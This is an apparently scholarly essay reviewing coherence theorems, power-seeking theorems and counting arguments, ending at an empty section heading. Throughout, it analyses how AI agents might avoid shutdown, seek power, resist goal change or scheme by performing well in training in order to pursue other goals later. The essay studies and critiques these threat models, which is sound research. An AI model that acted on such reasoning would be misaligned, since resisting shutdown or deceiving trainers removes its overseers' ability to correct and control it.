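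Yudkowsky shows how these preferences can lead to a loss. A coin toss decides whether a player gets to play at all, and a switch determines whether the prize is a certain $1 million (A) or a 90% chance of $5 million (B). The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the player prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, and so pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the toss allows the player to play, the player now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, ending up two cents worse off than if the switch had been left alone.

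But this only works on a player who doesn't look ahead. A player who expected to switch back would keep the first penny, since it would buy nothing. That player would still make the same two choices if offered the pairs of gambles separately, and so would still not be maximizing expected utility.

The essay describes a large family of coherence theorems that all point to expected utility. But Yudkowsky says in a footnote that the essay contains no real coherence theorem, only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For the real argument, he refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he does not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

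### What each theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. There are four axioms:

1. Completeness. For any two lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
2. Transitivity. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
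3. Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the probability goes to some third lottery Z in both cases.
4. Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof is correct, but neither the axioms nor the conclusion mentions trades, resources or losses. Anyone who uses the theorem in the coherence argument has to show separately that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose something.

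Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form, but it derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. It requires its own axioms, which again include completeness, and it doesn't refer to losses either.

Dutch book arguments do involve losses, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. If somebody gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%, they will value an offer of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails at 0.48 + 0.56 = 1.04 apples. They will therefore give up a whole apple for it, and are certain to end up with 0.8. An agent is open to such bets if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability. This result is about beliefs, however, and somebody who gives a fair coin exactly 50% can still have circular preferences among cities.

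Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument. Roughly, a policy is undominated by any other if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world. Suppose one policy scores 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, another scores 0 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, and a third scores 1 either way. Tossing a coin between the first two averages 2 in either weather, so it dominates the third. The third policy is also not the best for any probability of rain, because one of the first two always averages at least 2.

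So the theorem derives the probabilities from the absence of dominated strategies, but it takes the scores of 4, 0 and 1 as given. Those scores already put every result on a single scale, and an agent whose preferences fit on such a scale has complete and transitive preferences.

### The egg and the album

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published *There are no coherence theorems*. By a coherence theorem he meant one stating that any agent that does not act like an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He checked the theorems that people cited and found that none of them states this. The premise people had most often left unstated was completeness, which requires an agent's preferences to rank every pair of options. Thornley traced the mistake to Omohundro's paper, which in his reading treats any preferences without cycles as complete, even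 though such preferences can leave many pairs of options unranked.

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something, because there are two ways to lack a preference between two options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. Someone else might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and might still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls the second attitude a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom rules out.

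The usual argument against gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off even though it accepted each one willingly. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and may trade it for B, since it does not prefer A to B. It may then trade B for A-minus, since it does not prefer B to A-minus either. After both trades it has lost a dollar, and this can happen even if it knew about both offers from the beginning.

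The agent's preferences allow each trade but don't require it, so the agent can protect itself by never choosing something worse than an option it has turned down. After giving up A for B, the album, it refuses to trade B for A-minus, because A-minus is worse than A. It loses nothing by keeping the album, which it doesn't consider worse than A.

Thornley also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between D and E. The rule forbids D because D is worse than A. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if E were worse than D. But then both options would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

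The other axioms are affected too. The most careful money pumps are in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, and its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson also argued that rationality requires people to obey the axioms, whereas the argument about AI needs the claim that advanced systems will obey them.

Groups of people are a familiar example of agents that avoid losses despite gaps in their preferences. In a committee of two, one member might love the egg and the other the album, while both like money. If they accept a trade only when both agree, they will never swap A for B or B for A-minus, so nobody can pump money out of them, although the committee as a whole does not rank the egg against the album. A defender of coherence theorems had made a similar point about idealized financial markets, which waste nothing but generally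 do not behave like a single maximizer. The defender called this "a pretty big red flag" and suspected that the real coherence theorem was still to be found.

But a committee can lose out in another way. Suppose a different committee has one member who cares about speed and one who cares about accuracy, and a coin toss decides which of two offers they get. On heads they can gain 10 units of speed for 1 of accuracy, and on tails 10 of accuracy for 1 of speed. If each member vetoes the offer that hurts them, they gain nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes up, much as legislators trade votes, they gain 4.5 units of each on average. Thornley's rule does not help here, because nobody has turned anything down before the coin lands. The committee's preferences allow the deal, so they can avoid this loss too, but in doing so they act as if they had a rate of exchange between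 speed and accuracy. An agent that cares about averages and can plan ahead therefore has some reason to narrow the gaps in its preferences.

### The argument over the name

Many of the replies to Thornley were about his title. Some readers thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result was obviously a coherence theorem. Others preferred Yudkowsky's looser description, in which a coherence theorem says that an agent that avoids working against its own goals in some sense has a corresponding kind of consistency. Yudkowsky wrote his essay for Arbital, and that site's page *Coherence theorems* also uses the term broadly, to include theorems that start from some consistent feature of an agent's beliefs or decisions and match it to a mathematical structure.

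Thornley replied that however people filled in the looser description, either no theorem would fit it or the one that did would be too weak for the argument about AI. He seems right about the argument, but I don't think this is a reason to prefer his title.

One commenter answered with a small theorem of their own. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world x to world y. Suppose the agent never loses money overall on a series of moves that ends where it began. Then if the agent would pay to go from x to y and from y to z, it would have to be paid to go from z back to x, because otherwise the three moves together would be a money pump. The commenter pointed out that the definition of A assumes completeness, because it gives a number for every pair of worlds and so lets the agent compare any two. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out cycles, which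 is less than expected utility requires.

By the end of that exchange, the two agreed on what the theorems say. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had merely left out a condition, as people often do when they put mathematics into English. The commenter advised arguing openly that an AI will have preferences and goals, or listing this as an assumption. Bales also concluded that the argument from exploitation fails, but thought the way it fails teaches something about how to model advanced AI.

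### Utility over whole histories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a separate objection in 2018. Even if we know that an advanced AI maximizes expected utility, we can't infer anything about its behaviour unless we also know what the utility is about. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to all others. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's reasoning in two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. The comment accepts this logic but argues that Shah missed an important connection between utility maximization and goal-directedness.

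Money pumps have the same problem. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but if they wanted a few days in Paris, the airline has not exploited them. To call the round trip a loss, we have to assume that the traveller cares only about where they end up.

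One defender of the original argument replied that training would remove strange preferences about histories, because a training environment that grades results penalizes strategies that run in circles, much as evolution did with animals. Another participant answered that this is a good argument, but that it adds a premise the theorems lack, that the AI cares about outcomes. Shah agreed that the theorems have content given further assumptions, such as that resources are limited and the agent doesn't mind how it spends them. He was objecting to attempts to infer from mathematics alone that an intelligent AI is dangerous. He later came to think that powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed, because he had become more optimistic about what reinforcement learning could achieve.

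John Wentworth and David Lorell tried to state the missing restriction exactly in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). In their model, an agent moves through a series of states, and its current state and action fully determine the next state. Only the final state has any value. They prove that some policies cannot be optimal for any such values, except in the trivial case where every final state is worth the same.

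One example is an agent that can reach every state from every other state but always stays where it is. If staying in x is optimal when y is available, x must be worth at least as much as y. The agent also stays in y when x is available, so y must be worth at least as much as x, and the two are equal. The same argument applies to every pair of states, so all states have the same value. The general proof works backwards from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. Whenever a policy chooses x over y in one place and y over x in another, x and y must have the same value. A policy fails the test exactly when such reversals link all the final states together.

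The theorem needs no bets or hostile traders, and it answers Shah's objection within its setting, because a twitching robot is no longer automatically a maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell stress that the theorem depends on restricting rewards at earlier steps, since if those rewards can take any value, every policy is optimal for some rewards. They think coherence is informative about agents that plan for results far away in time. They also note that the theorem involves no uncertainty, so it yields no probabilities, and that the proof fails if the agent cannot see the whole state.

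Readers pointed out two further limits in comments on *A simple toy coherence theorem*. One observed that the theorem starts with values for outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually try to derive those values from preferences. This again assumes completeness, because assigning a number to every final state ranks all of them. The agent that always stays put might be a committee whose members veto every move, but the model can describe it only as indifferent to everything or not optimal.

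The other limit is that if each final state can be reached by only one path, any behaviour is optimal for an agent that wanted to end up where it did. Wentworth's side replied that this was "technically correct". A second commenter gave the example of a house with two doors and two prize rooms. An agent that goes to room A from the front door and room B from the side door looks inconsistent, until we count "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" as different states. The same thing can happen with Thornley's agent, because it has to remember what it has turned down, so its memory must be part of the state. Holding the album after giving up A is then a different state from simply holding the album. In practice, many paths do lead to the same state as far as anyone can measure, so the theorem still applies to agents whose goals do not depend on how they got there.

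### Grace's answer: a pull towards coherence

Grace accepted that any behaviour is compatible with maximizing some utility function, but argued that this matters less than people thought. A consideration can make some behaviour much more likely without ruling anything out, and an agent may be in conflict with itself even if an observer could explain its behaviour as coherent.

She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one for $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. One could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the program really has three simpler preferences, for having a membership, for having a better one, and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, then it has a reason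 to change by its own standards. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and competition from more consistent systems would add to the pressure.

Grace also expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. She thinks an agent willing to buy a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will more likely settle on a price of about twelve than come to care about some exact sequence of purchases. This is plausible, but her example is close to a preferential gap. An agent that pays fifteen blue balls for a red one and later sells it back for ten has lost five. It can avoid such losses by settling on a price, as Grace expects, or by following Thornley's rule and refusing to end up with ten blue balls after turning down fifteen. Which it does depends on how it notices and repairs its mistakes.

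Grace does not claim to know how strong the pull toward coherence is. People have had a very long time to become consistent and still make the incompatible choices about $1 million and $5 million. She also allows that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences, and says it is unclear whether an incoherent creature should want to become coherent. Her version is weaker than Omohundro's, but it is a causal claim that people could test on real systems.

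### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps for safety. If an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, it has no reason to resist shutdown to get a longer one. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes experiments on this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length.

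The agents move around a small grid, collect coins, and can press a button that makes the game longer. Cullen and colleagues score them on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each game length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Agents trained with a specially designed reward came close to the maximum on both.

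An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths could also be indifferent between them, rather than having a gap in its preferences. Making one option better tests this, because an indifferent agent would then switch to that option. Thorstad points out that a fully neutral agent keeps choosing evenly however many coins the longer game offers, which indicates a gap. This behavior is also his main objection. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred, an ordinary agent takes the hundred, while a neutral one averages 50.5. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to somebody who reasons that they will be better off not paying taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying affects the chance of jail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

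So these agents incur a loss if it is measured in coins, but not by the preferences that Cullen and colleagues tried to instil, which do not rank a long game with a hundred coins above a short game with one. Shah's point applies here too, because the agents learned to be neutral by pursuing a reward, and someone could still describe them as maximizing it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives up a different axiom, continuity. It proposes a robot with lexicographic utilities, which compares options by the most important consideration and looks at the next one only to break ties, as in alphabetical order. Suppose that obeying a shutdown instruction comes first and doing its task well comes second. Then any chance of disobedience, however small, makes an option worse than certain obedience with mediocre work. This violates continuity,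 so no single utility function represents the robot's preferences. The robot can still rank all its plans and pick the best one, so it never has to pursue a plan that is worse by its own ranking. It is still a maximizer in a broad sense, but it is a counterexample to the first premise of the coherence argument as people usually state it.

It is harder to say whether a capable agent would keep its preferential gaps. In the comments on the toy theorem, one reader traced part of the disagreement to how far a superintelligence would "iron out wrinkles" of this kind. Thornley's rule removes the pressure to give up the gaps that comes from trades like the egg and the album, but not the pressure on an agent that can plan before it knows which offers it will get. The gridworld experiments don't test either pressure, since their agents collect coins and press buttons, and nobody offers them a series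 of trades or the chance to rewrite their own preferences.

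## Power-seeking theorems: what holds for most reward functions

Knowing that an agent maximizes something isn't enough to predict its behaviour, as Shah's twitching robot showed. The instrumental convergence thesis is an attempt to predict part of that behaviour anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012. He argued that some things help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever they ultimately want. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that computes digits of pi both do badly if somebody switches them off. Later writers grouped most of these aims under the word "power", and the expectation that AI will seek power became one premise in Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

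Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom's statement conflates the claim that power would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Gallow might find it useful to be a billionaire, but he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. A forecast of what AI will do needs the second claim, which depends on costs, risks and alternatives. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

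Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a theorem. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an early one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which models a universe of separate regions and an agent that moves resources among them. The agent loses nothing by draining a region it is indifferent to. The model has detailed rules for how resources grow and how the agent's goals add up across regions. The best-known theorems do without such rules. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) starts only from the layout of an environment, meaning which situations can follow which.

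### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision problems, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The environment is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent collects each time it is there. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how patient the agent is, since a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy collects a larger discounted total. V*(s, γ) is the discounted total that an optimal policy collects from state s.

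They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they take the best an agent could do from a state under each reward function and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

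Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off stays off, so it gets the same reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average. A robot in a hall can stay there, or it can move to the garden and stay there, so it can pick the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. The hall therefore has a power of 2/3, and being off has a power of 1/2.

This definition of power does not imply that optimal agents always seek it. In a small map in the paper's appendix, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, so for most reward functions it is not the best choice.

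### What "most" counts

A state's power is an average over reward functions, so it depends on which reward functions are included. If all of them reward the robot only for being off, the off state has the most power. Early versions of the paper avoided this by assuming that the rewards of different states are independent and identically distributed. The 2021 version instead considers permutations of the rewards across states.

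A permutation of a reward function assigns the same values to the states in a different order. Turner and colleagues write X ≥most Y if, for every distribution over reward functions, at least as many of its distinct permutations make X larger than Y as make Y larger than X.

Their two main results compare sets of options. F(s) is the set of futures open to an agent in state s. Each future lists the discounted number of times the agent visits each state. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns F(s′) into a subset of F(s).

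1. States with more options tend to have more power. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).
2. Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let P(a) be the probability that action a is optimal in the current state. If the futures that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′, and the agent can reach these two regions only through a and a′, then P(a) ≥most P(a′).

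The proof swaps the labels "off" and "hall". When the robot is off, it has one future, "off forever", and the swap turns this into "hall forever", which is one of the futures open from the hall. For any reward function under which being off is better than being in the hall, swapping the rewards of those two states gives a function under which the hall is better. No two functions become the same function when swapped, so the hall is better under at least as many reward functions as being off is.

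Each of these majorities applies to only one pair of states. The reward functions that rank the hall above being off may not be the ones that rank some third state above the hall, so we can't chain the comparisons into a single ranking that most reward functions share.

A further result covers very patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to settle in any given state if they could settle in others instead. Since an agent cannot leave a shutdown state, they tend to avoid shutdown. The paper's example is Pac-Man. If he goes left, a ghost kills him and the game stays on its final screen, while the other direction leads to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's own score.

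In a simple example, a patient robot can end up off, in the kitchen, in the garage or in the garden, and it stays wherever it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these end states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so it is best in exactly a quarter of the assignments.

Suppose we describe the same robot in more detail: when it shuts down, it can set a light on its casing to one of nine colours. Shutdown now accounts for nine of the twelve end states. If we assign a different reward to each state, the highest reward goes to an "off" state in three-quarters of the permutations, so shutting down is best in those cases. The robot's influence on the rest of the world is the same as before.

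If the robot does not care about the colour, the nine "off" states should all have the same reward, and permuting them only as a block brings the share back to a quarter. But the theorem counts every permutation. To make a forecast from the theorem, we must assume that counting permutations of the states, as the modeller happened to list them, is a good guide to which goals real agents will have.

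Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this premise. In a footnote, they say that their "most" gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely than others in practice. They add in the discussion that people do have prior information, because designers try to specify a good reward function, though one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Someone who reads the whole paper will find the premise, but someone who knows only the title, or the phrase "most reward functions", could easily take the result to be about most AI systems.

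### Three objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. His first objection is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the fear is justified only if many agents would pursue some aim so far that success would permanently disempower people. He notes that an agent could seek power in the theorems' sense in order to save the whales. To connect the theorems to disempowerment, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They do not prove this, and they say that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

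This objection succeeds, but a smaller result still holds. Thorstad treats shutdown avoidance mainly as a reply to people who say we could always switch off an AI that was trying to take over. But the theorems also cover agents with harmless goals, and a machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi is already a problem if it won't let anyone turn it off. The theorems don't establish how much harm such a machine would do to stay on.

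His second objection is a construction called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states, in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the second theorem implies that going to Dreamland tends to be optimal. If a defender accepts this, designers could easily remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. The defender could reply that a clever agent would see through the trick because all the states in Dreamland are much alike, but would then have to give up counting states as the basis of the argument.

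The mathematics here is right, for the same reason that nine coloured lights tripled the share in the robot example. The defender's second option is better. Goals are usually about things like paperclips, money or people's health, and a machine stuck counting sheep cannot affect any of these, whichever sheep it counts. The states outside Dreamland do differ in such ways, which is a reason to count them separately and Dreamland only once. But this is a premise about what goals AI systems will have, and much of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed to need no such premise. With this premise, the argument for shutdown avoidance is plausible, but it is close to the informal argument Bostrom had already made.

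Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own reward function, not on permutations of it. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rather rob her, but he does not think he came close to being that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most permutations favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Earlier, in his 2024 paper, Thorstad objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgement.

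This is logically correct, but it is less clear what should replace the count. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to have learned enough about morality to prefer its own shutdown to the disempowerment of humanity. Part of his evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could therefore recognize the right answer when asked, but neither this conversation nor a count of permutations settles whether training also leads an agent to act on such knowledge in long tasks where nobody asks.

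### Turner's reassessment and the second paper

Turner now criticises the first paper himself, for reasons that have little to do with Dreamland. He considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and he says the paper mistakenly treats reward as what the agent wants. In training, reward is a signal that adjusts the network to make some kinds of behaviour more likely. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits may come to want biscuits, or may just get into the habit of sitting. Similarly, a network may end up with goals that differ from the reward, or with no clear goals at all. A theorem about which reward functions make shutdown a bad choice therefore doesn't establish which agents will avoid shutdown.

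Turner added disclaimers about this to the first paper. He still likes the theorems and thinks they are informative about agents that choose plans based on their results, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce. But he considers the usual worries about utility maximizers subtly misguided, and he hesitated to publicize the sequel because he thought it might reinforce them.

That sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the premise that the agent is optimal. It covers any procedure that takes a setting θ and produces a decision. The setting might be a utility function, or the reward that developers use in training. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(B | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in B. A setting favours B if p(B | θ) > p(A | θ), and favours A if the reverse holds. The procedure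 is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such permutations, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

The paper's version of Pac-Man has three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, Pac-Man walks into the ghost. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes him survive, so for every assignment of values that favours death, there are two that favour staying alive.

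This argument does not depend on optimality. It covers a procedure that picks an outcome at random, and one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A only if the number is 1, but not one that always chooses A. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the first move in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They show that a simple learning algorithm, which tries out the moves and keeps the one that seems best, is retargetable from "down" to each of the other four moves. They expect training methods to become more retargetable as those methods improve.

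The premise is now about the training process, and it can be false, for example if the process cannot find the states that developers want to reward. This makes the second paper more relevant to real systems than the first. But "most" still refers to a count of settings. The procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 avoids A for five of the six numbers, but somebody who always enters 1 will get A every time. Developers choose their training rewards deliberately, so we can't infer how likely they are to choose a bad reward from the number of bad rewards available.

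### Goals that training leaves open

A better candidate for something nobody chooses is what an agent will want in situations that training did not cover. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) builds a theorem on this idea. It assumes that the agent learns a goal in training, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

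Now suppose that the agent arrives in a new situation where it can shut itself down, and that none of the states it can reach from there, including shutdown, came up in training. Shuffling the rewards among these unseen states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data, so every shuffled version stays in the set of compatible goals. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward of shutdown with that of a state the agent can return to repeatedly produces a goal that favours staying on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% when n is 9. If training picks one of these goals at random, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

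This is the strongest reply to the objection about permuted rewards, because the permutations are now goals that training could not distinguish. Krakovna and Kramar also list their assumptions at the end of the paper, including the random draw, which applies the principle of indifference. A critic can therefore dispute the assumptions one at a time. Two besides the random draw deserve attention.

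One assumption is that no reward is negative. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but collects the rewards of other states on every visit. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 2 at every step is worth about 20 in total, which is better than a single reward of 10 for shutdown. A sufficiently patient agent will therefore avoid shutdown for almost any goal that offers a positive reward elsewhere, even before the rewards are shuffled among states. If all rewards were negative, the same agent would choose to shut down. The first paper does not have this problem, because its shutdown state also gives a reward at every step, so adding a constant to all rewards or subtracting one does not change the optimal policy.

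The other assumption is that the new situation has no overlap with training. Developers could make this false by including shutdown in the training. Even when the situation is new, a shuffle treats the reward of each unseen state as unrelated to anything the agent has learned. Krakovna and Kramar first describe a goal as an internal representation of features that the agent favours or disfavours, and then simplify it to a number for each state. An agent that had learned a feature such as "the operator is satisfied" would carry it into new states, so its rewards there would not be a random shuffle. CoinRun illustrates this too, since the agent's behaviour in the altered levels was wrong but quite orderly, as it kept doing what had always worked in training.

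### Random desires, with two results

Gallow and the philosopher Christian Tarsney both assume, for the sake of argument, that an AI's goals are random, but they reach different conclusions about what would follow.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world could be. Gallow assumes that our uncertainty about each number is symmetric around the same mean, and that learning one number reveals nothing about the others. In a single choice between any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71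 for an act with two equally likely results. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be either the best or the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

When an agent makes a series of choices, Gallow finds two more biases, towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that leave it more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the idea behind the first, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Staying alive may even leave more to chance than dying, if the agent is new to the world and disrupts it.

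*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the thesis more support. Tarsney's random agent has a utility for each final outcome, drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules nothing out and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. He compares situations by the lotteries an agent could bring about in them. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

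Survival is useful on this account because an agent that survives can either do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened without it, or do something else. This argument is better than counting end states because it would still hold if shutdown were split into nine states, as long as the surviving agent could still choose any of them. Tarsney makes a similar argument for free information, which an agent can always ignore.

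Much of the disagreement about survival is about what counts as the same outcome. Tarsney allows doing nothing and being dead to lead to the same outcome, though he calls this an idealization. Gallow objects that a real agent may care how things came about. He therefore assumes that different acts always lead to different worlds, so the results of one act can never include those of another. He says that Turner and colleagues, like Tarsney, let different acts lead to the same result. The same question came up in the example of the house with two doors. Tarsney's assumption is reasonable for an agent that cares only about results. It fits poorly for an agent that has learned to dislike resisting its operators, because that agent sees a difference between staying on against their wishes and being off, even if it does nothing while on.

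Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three an equal chance. Another lets it give any one outcome a 1/2 chance and the others 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option most agents choose therefore depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, and treating all outcomes alike does not determine which.

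This problem becomes less serious when the power an agent could gain is very great. Whatever an agent's utilities are, no situation is better for it than being able to bring about any outcome with certainty, and coming close to such power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is a better guide to AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than to systems in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Even absolute power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. He imagines people ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings but are so meek that they would all go along with any other suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one agent's power does limit another's, but Tarsney leaves the conditions for this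 to later work. He also does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

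## Counting arguments for scheming: how possible outcomes of training are weighed

Krakovna and Kramar's estimate that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown treated the agent's goal as a random draw from all the goals that fit its training. The best-known argument for expecting AI systems to scheme relies on a similar draw. Scheming means behaving well in training to gain power or pursue other goals later. A scheming model would earn high reward because a model that earns low reward gets changed or never gets used.

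Joe Carlsmith stated the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on whether training could produce such models:

1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the current episode (a single training task), because high reward now would help with nearly all such goals later.
3. So there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward models of other kinds.
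4. Other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

This is the strict counting argument. It uses no symbols, but it turns a comparison of sizes into a comparison of probabilities. Let S be the number of goals that would make a model scheme, and N the number of other goals that would also earn high reward. The chance of a schemer is then S/(S + N), which is 99.9% for a thousand scheming goals and one other. Carlsmith didn't write this formula, and he put "more" in quotation marks, which suggests some unease about the count. But a reader needs something like the formula to get from the third step to the fourth.

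In the looser version, the hazy counting argument, Carlsmith claims only that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training won't select a schemer. He finds this version more compelling, though he admits it is "not especially principled". He also thinks some form of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for expecting schemers.

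In 2023, Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that was somewhat better than humans, aware of its situation, and trained with standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. He thought the risk would rise with more powerful models. He did not take his estimate directly from the count of possible outcomes, which would have given a much higher number.

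### Equal chances for which possibilities?

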